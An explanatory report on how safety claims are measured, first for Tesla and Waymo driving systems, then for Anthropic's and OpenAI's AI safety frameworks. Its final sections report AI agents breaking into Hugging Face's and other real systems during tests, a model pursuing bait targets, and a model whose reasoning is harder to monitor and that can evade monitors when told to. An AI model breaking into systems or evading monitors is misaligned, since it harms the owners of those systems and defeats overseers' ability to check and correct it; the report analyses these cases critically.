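From May 2021 Tesla described its system on its website as designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. Tesla then changed the product's name from "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

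Tesla included another definition in the pay award for Musk that it reported to the American financial regulator in November 2025. Shareholders had approved the award, worth up to $1 trillion, with about 75% support. One of its milestones is 10 million subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Asianet Newsable. The award defines FSD as an advanced driving system that provides "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", whatever name Tesla sells it under.

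| Date | Key words | What the car would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Level 5 autonomy" | Drive anywhere a person could, with nobody ready to take over |
| 2021 | "no action required" | Complete short and long trips without help from the person in the driver's seat |
| After November 2023 | "(Supervised)" | Steer, brake and accelerate while a person watches and stays responsible |
| 2025 | "autonomous or similar" | Drive itself, or do something similar, in some conditions |

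Adding "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" was an improvement, although Tesla did it under pressure from a regulator. The new name describes what the product does, and a driver who believes it is less likely to look away from the road. But it also dropped the promise of what the car would do in the future, which did nothing for people who had bought a car because of that promise.

The pay award is harder to judge because much depends on how "similar" is read. On a natural reading, a system that still needs supervision could count, so Tesla could reach the subscription milestone without building the car it promised in 2016. In the award's defence, a contract that runs for years needs a definition that still applies if the product is renamed. The award also includes a separate milestone of a million robotaxis in commercial service, so Tesla has not dropped driverless cars as a goal.

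### California's case over the names

An administrative law judge heard California's case against Tesla in July 2025. In December, the California DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "Autopilot", its name for an older set of driver-assistance features, was misleading and broke state law. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) extends the finding to "Full Self-Driving Capability".

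The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla stopped using the name in its Californian marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The DMV added that the cars still could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

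According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla is also suing the DMV in the Superior Court of California to overturn the ruling. Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's complaint that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor.

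The lack of consumer witnesses is a weakness if the question is whether the names misled anyone. The warnings are a weaker defence because, for a time, Tesla's website also described trips that needed no action from the driver.

Some customers have sued Tesla separately. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The decision therefore left open whether the statement was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

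### Miles between crashes

In 2018 Tesla began publishing a quarterly safety report that gave the average number of miles its cars travelled between crashes. For the first quarter of 2021, it reported about 4.2 million miles with Autopilot on, and about 2 million with Autopilot off but active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, on. Tesla compared these figures with a national average of one crash every 484,000 miles, which made a Tesla on Autopilot look almost nine times as safe as an ordinary car.

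The biggest problem with the national comparison is that the two figures define a crash differently. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it said happened in nearly any crash at about 12 miles per hour or more. The national figure came from crashes reported to the police, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag.

The definition of a crash can make a very large difference to the crash rate. An American study recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Their age-adjusted rate was one crash every 3.7 million miles counting only airbag deployments, one every 150,000 miles counting every crash severe enough to report to the police, and one every 38,000 miles counting minor bumps as well. Tesla's definition is broader than airbag deployments alone, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these figures to compare with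 its 4.2 million miles.

The comparison also set fairly new cars against the whole American fleet. In insurance research that Waymo cites on its safety page, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below the average for all cars and 90% below the average for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This implies that newer cars with human drivers had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall.

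One flaw in the comparison made Tesla look worse. The national figure appears to divide miles by crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so an individual car is in a crash almost twice as often as the national figure suggests.

Safety figures are also harder to interpret when they are given in miles per crash. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if the starting figure is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter if the starting figure is 750,000. Waymo therefore reports crashes per million miles.

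### Goodall's reanalysis

Tesla's comparison between its own cars with and without Autopilot avoids most of these problems, because both figures cover the same make of car and use the same definition of a crash. But drivers used Autopilot mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, estimated how much of the difference in crash rates this explained. He used Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot.

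Tesla published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles behind its averages, and did not separate motorways from other roads. Goodall had to take the missing numbers from elsewhere. For the first quarter of 2021 the calculation goes as follows:

1. Tesla's figures convert to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it.
2. A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which Goodall treated as motorways, accounted for 93% of the miles with Autopilot and 30% of the miles without it.
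3. In the study of 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on motorways. If the same holds for Autopilot and its motorway rate is *f*, then 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9. This gives a rate of 22.3 on motorways and 44.9 on other roads.
4. The drivers in that study did 28% of their miles on motorways. On the same mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. The same method gives 49.5 without Autopilot.

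Goodall then adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers. Drivers under 25 crash more than twice as often as average. If Tesla drivers had the national mix of ages, Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher.

| First quarter of 2021 | With Autopilot | Without Autopilot | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
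| Tesla's figures | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |
| Adjusted for road type and age | About 43 | About 55 | 22% |

Adjusting for road type cut Autopilot's average advantage over all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%. In two quarters of 2019, the adjusted crash rate was slightly higher with Autopilot than without it. The age adjustment raises both rates by the same proportion, so it leaves the percentage gap between them unchanged, but it makes Teslas look less safe compared with other cars.

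Goodall's 10% is a rough estimate. It relies on data from a few cars, driven mostly around Boston, and assumes that Teslas have the same ratio of crashes on different roads as other cars. Some remaining differences probably make Autopilot look safer than it is. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave a motorway, which are riskier moments, although Tesla counts a crash if Autopilot was on within the five seconds before impact.

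Autopilot's advantage in Goodall's adjusted figures also grew, from an average of about 2% in the first six quarters to 19% in the last five. The software may have improved, but the last five quarters began in January 2020, and the pandemic changed how and where people drove.

### Tesla's revisions

Tesla changed how it reported its figures just after the period Goodall studied. From the second quarter of 2021, it used only two categories, driving with and without "Autopilot technology". It was unclear how the old categories fitted into the new ones, so readers could no longer compare figures from before and after the change.

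In January 2022 Tesla revised its past reports to fit the new categories. It also corrected some figures, explaining that it had counted some crashes twice and included others too mild to meet its definition. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), Goodall found that the changes were concentrated in one category, driving without active safety features, which was surprising because most drivers leave those features on. Tesla's explanation may be complete, but nobody else could confirm it without the underlying counts.

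In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), including a comparison for driving off the highway, which partly answers the objection about road type. But the crash rate of a supervised system measures the software and the driver together. A driver who brakes in time prevents a crash that the software might have caused, so even a perfectly matched comparison would not show how safely the car would drive alone.

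### Counting disengagements

California had tried to measure how well test cars drove alone by requiring companies testing them in the state to report *disengagements*, the occasions when the automated system hands control to the test driver or the driver takes over. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement, as if the company with the highest figure had the best car.

In 2020 Waymo and its rival Cruise both publicly rejected the measure. They had a commercial interest in doing so, but also a good case. Suppose one company tests for 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and reports two disengagements, while another tests for 10,000 miles in central San Francisco and reports 20. The second company may have the better car even though its rate is ten times worse. A company can also improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, a simple example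 of Goodhart's law that makes testing more dangerous.

Crashes are closer to what people care about than disengagements, but the early numbers were too small to support many conclusions. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, counted twelve crashes in California's reports, all at low speed, with the automated car at fault in only one. Months with more automated miles tended to have more crashes, so a crash count is hard to interpret without the mileage. Disengagement counts also stop being useful once a company removes the test driver, because nobody is left in the car to take over.

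### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars operate at Level 4. The company compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
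|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo takes its crash data from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

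The company's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles of driving and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

In the newest figures, the reduction also varies by type of crash. Over the distance Waymo's cars drove, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had about 169. In some categories, such as head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

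People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the missing ones. It assumes, based on national research, that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes in the table, which probably favours human drivers.

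Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison of deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable one. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show that its cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day.

### An independent check

Because Waymo publishes its mileage by place and year, other researchers can test its claim with their own methods. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger tested it in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They used the reports that all companies with driverless cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024.

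Many of these reports describe trivial events, such as a parking gate striking a car. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They concluded that 577 of the 736 crashes in their final sample would not have been reported, so a critic who counts every report greatly overstates the danger.

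Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met the standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 25% to 40% of the human rate, which accounts for chance but not for mistakes in judging the descriptions. However, the researchers counted 39 crashes they were unsure about against Waymo. Without them, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

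Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven so little there that this figure is almost meaningless. Nobody died in the driverless crashes, but this is also weak evidence, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. But people in the other vehicle can still be hurt, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the Waymo, so the empty cars probably explain only part of Waymo's advantage.

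The study also shows how much the benchmark matters. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense, riskier districts where its taxis work. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it depends on a model that Waymo chose. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate on the IIHS benchmark and 90% below it on Waymo's own benchmark.

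Waymo lets anyone download the data behind its adjustment, along with the reference number of every crash it counts, so a sceptic can redo the calculation with another benchmark. NHTSA's reporting order specifies which crashes the company must report. Goodall had none of this for Tesla and had to take the most important numbers from studies of other drivers.

Other companies with driverless cars are nearly as hard to check as Tesla. They have to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and covers every company that files reports. But if one company's cars crashed twice as often as another's in every category, the two would have the same mix, so only a requirement to publish mileage would allow crash rates to be compared across companies.

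Crash rates also leave out some of what people mean by a safe car. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today (2026). There was no collision, and such delays rarely appear in the reports companies file with NHTSA.

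## AI companies' safety frameworks: from promises to pause to published risk reports

Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because both have crashed many times. The companies that build the most capable AI models also worry about harms with no such record, such as an amateur using a model to make a biological weapon. They cannot wait for data on such harms, so since 2023 they have published rules for what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing harm on that scale. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have both rewritten their rules as their models came closer to having the dangerous capabilities the rules describe.

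### If-then commitments

A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. A typical framework works like this:

1. The company chooses a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out what a model would have to do to make it more likely.
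2. It turns this into a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. An example is the ability to guide someone with basic technical training through making a known biological weapon.
3. It tests each new model, trying hard to draw out everything the model can do, because an attacker would.
4. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some make the model harder to misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
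5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company waits.

Waiting can put a company at a disadvantage, because rivals may release their models in the meantime. To avoid waiting, a company can raise the threshold, weaken the safeguards or drop the promise to wait. Any of these changes may also be an honest correction, since companies wrote their first thresholds for models that did not yet exist.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

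Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to fill them in later. It described the policy as a public promise not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

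When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version, it said it had hoped in 2023 that the policy would make its own staff finish the safeguards before a launch and that other companies would copy it. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had hoped to use that as evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act. It had also hoped that by the time models reached the highest levels, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could build alone.

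The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced tests named in advance with a written report in which Anthropic would use whatever evidence it thought best to argue that a model had or had not reached a threshold.

By then Anthropic had departed from the old rules. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the changelog on its website that it had replaced the listed tasks with ones it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Its latest round of tests had been three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and one set had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

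An argued case can include better tests as they appear, which matters when a test can go out of date within a year. But outsiders can check whether a model passed a named test much more easily than whether a company has weighed its evidence fairly. Version 2.0 also extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes the tests worse. That is plausible, but a three-day delay was a weak reason to add three months.

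Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, revised a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of attacker from whom the company must protect its model weights. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in the same month.

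This change can reasonably be defended. Theft by employees who need access to the weights for their work is among the hardest to prevent, and a standard should not promise protection that a company cannot provide. Anthropic also recorded the change publicly. But it narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, and kept the name "ASL-3". The insider footnote was a smaller step towards an approach that Anthropic rejected in 2026, when it said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that "made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have been contrary to the spirit of the policy.

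### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the new and old versions for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic cannot keep risks acceptable | It implied that it would pause training and release | It makes no such commitment |
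| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Account of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

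The new policy contains two lists of safeguards. The first is what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone.

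Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor that protects its models better, if it can do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic also revised its list of dangers, adding sabotage by AI models with access to sensitive systems, redefining the threshold for automated AI research, and removing nuclear and radiological weapons. It dropped its references to cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and suggested that Anthropic might now think these risks unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

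The old policy defined responsible development as keeping risk below an acceptable level. Under the new one, Anthropic can publish a report concluding that the industry's overall risk is too high and release its model anyway, provided it explains why. The policy still has "responsible" in its name, but the word now means being open about risk more than it did before.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk depends on what every developer does. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the chance falls from 5% to 4%, and the other four take its customers. If the most careful company is the one that pauses, the remaining 4% may grow, because less careful companies then lead the field. Anthropic adds that it would lose its ability to do useful safety research if it fell behind.

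All five companies could make this argument, and if they did, the chance would stay at 5% even if they would all prefer a joint pause. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real but conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only a rule covering every company would solve it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI developers, which a company in its position has strong commercial reasons to believe.

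Anthropic also argues that its old policy gave it a reason to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic says it often is. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

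By its own account, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases, so it did not act on the incentive at ASL-3. The safeguards for higher levels would have been much harder to provide. Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If a company knows it cannot meet the next standard, it has a strong reason to keep finding that its models do not quite require it. Removing the penalty makes it easier for a company to report a bad finding honestly, but it also means that the finding has fewer consequences.

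### The escape clause

How much Anthropic gave up depends on a footnote in the old policy. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version greatly widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, while putting significant effort into persuading the American government to act.

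From October 2024, Anthropic's promise to pause depended on how its competitors behaved. The promise was weakest in a close race with careless rivals, when a pause would set the company back most. Version 3.0 made this condition much more visible.

Version 3.0 also reversed the default. Anthropic previously started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Suppose a security standard would cost $500 million a year and no rival adopts it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could go without the standard and wouldn't need an exception. Under the old version, it could also have gone without it, but it would have had to invoke an exception to its own rules, and staff, journalists and governments could have asked whether the exception applied.

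Williams and Freund think Anthropic had let people believe that the pause commitment was binding. Some of those people have since lost trust in the company's promises. Karnofsky himself said the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from implied commitments to pause.

### Why two critics became more positive

Williams and Freund first reacted to version 3.0 rather negatively. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning because it would have cost the company money, while a report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and then justified a release would attract much less attention. They worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

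They became more positive after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have put it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that each release added little risk, even when this was false. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add new measures. They preferred the third option because they thought a company should admit its limits openly rather than keep promises on paper that it will not carry out.

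This is a persuasive case for honesty, but Anthropic had other honest options. It could have kept the stricter default, moved the exception from the footnote into the main text, and promised to announce publicly each time it used the exception. Williams and Freund suggest further commitments that would not depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before releasing a very capable model.

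They were also less troubled by the loss of the pause because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out. Their doubt is a reason to be less confident in the company's remaining promises. But Anthropic credits the older policy with pushing it to develop the filters that ASL-3 required, which suggests that a firm requirement can change what a company does even if nobody is sure it would stop a launch.

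### Risk Reports and the roadmap

A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, along with any internal models it thinks pose significant additional risks. It explains how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, estimates the overall risk, and gives Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. It must also address the gaps between Anthropic's own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. According to Williams and Freund, no other leading AI company explains such decisions in a structured way. They add that the contents resemble those of the quarterly reports Californian law already requires, so Anthropic would have had to assemble some of this information anyway.

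Anthropic writes the risk reports and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 of its safety framework required an outside review only if a model could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams and Anthropic also judged its own redactions to be significant. Williams and Freund concluded that the company would be "grading its own homework", the same phrase Meta had used when it hired EY. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to review reports more widely.

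Anthropic partly met the objection in April 2026. Version 3.2 of its safety framework allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, to request an external review and approve the reviewers. A reviewer who sees the full report can test its reasoning, which goes further than EY's work on Meta's content labels.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades publicly but does not treat as binding. On 2 April 2026 the company announced that it had achieved two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Completing these activities does not show that a model had become harder to steal or misuse. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which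 should be more informative. Another goal, which is harder to meet just by starting a project, is to develop an automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do together.

In the same update, Anthropic said explicitly that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, as it and every other developer already could.

### OpenAI drops "medium"

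OpenAI made a similar change ten months before version 3.0. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each model, before and after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that grade was high or below.

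OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI may now release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The old rule applied to a model's grade after safeguards, so it did not ban models with high capabilities. OpenAI planned to find that grade by repeating its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI calls this approach flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would do badly on the tests and look harmless, even if a determined user could quickly get round the refusals. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, for example by paying experts to try to break it. This is a better way to find out whether a model is safe to release.

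The change also made the rule harder to enforce from outside. "Medium" had a written definition in each area, but OpenAI has not stated how small a risk must be before its safeguards have minimised it "sufficiently". OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" on this point when it announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog AI Lab Watch judged the new version clearly better than the old one, but noted that the sections on safeguards don't specify a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

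OpenAI said it had removed the low and medium levels because they played no part in its work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that any decent new model would reach medium anyway, but he still thought the lower levels helped readers compare models and track how the danger was growing. A model can now go from low to just below High without crossing a threshold that OpenAI has to report.

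OpenAI also rewrote some of the thresholds, making some easier to reach and others harder. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 this became "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model can reach sooner. OpenAI raised the threshold for biological and chemical weapons by removing a condition that made a model Critical if it could help anyone at all to make a known weapon of either kind.

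OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to ban political manipulation in its usage rules and to investigate influence operations.

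Rules for users are a sensible way to deal with ordinary propaganda. But in 2023 OpenAI had described a Critical persuader as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and called it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Its general definition of catastrophic harm was almost the same then as in 2025, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. A weapon that could control a state would seem to meet both definitions. OpenAI's new criteria include whether a harm is plausible and whether it can be measured. The company may have decided that such a model failed one of these tests, but it gave neither as its reason. Mowshowitz found the explanation unconvincing for much the same reason.

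OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which could apply before a rival had reached the threshold. But if the other developer's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI could still weaken its own considerably, because they would only have to remain slightly stronger.

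### A model reaches "Critical"

In August 2026 one of OpenAI's models became a test of the company's safety framework. If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 version required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

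In 2023, OpenAI published a hypothetical example in which its staff foresaw, six months ahead, that a model would reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

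OpenAI was already dealing with the aftermath of a cybersecurity test in which agents running on a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
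| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's framework required only part of the Astra slowdown, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required. OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have happened without any threshold. The possible Critical rating led OpenAI to apply its strictest security rules to work on Astra. OpenAI also extended automatic monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity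 it covered. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August.

It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it met the new security rules. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate controls within days, so work that complied with them could continue. It could also argue that until 1 September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. A critic could answer that the company wrote the standard after the model had arrived, judged its own compliance, and released the model 27 days after the first warning. The framework does not resolve the dispute because OpenAI had left the Critical standard blank.

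OpenAI had substantial evidence for releasing Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters would catch some of the rest. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in with bait targets. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. At first, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

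OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The release depended on monitoring as one of its main safeguards. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

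Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards brought Astra down two levels, from critical to medium. It may have done so, but it no longer assigns that grade, so the published results do not show whether it did.

The threshold led OpenAI to disclose a danger, spend money and delay work, but it did not hold the company to a standard written in advance. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A new version that spells out the Critical standard would make the next case much easier to judge. OpenAI would need a very good explanation for moving the Critical level above Astra.

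Anthropic decided differently, saying on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its policy in February, and by 18 August it had disclosed that its own models, too, had broken into real systems during tests. None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, so the removal may still be defensible, but the break-ins make it harder to excuse the lack of an explanation for it.

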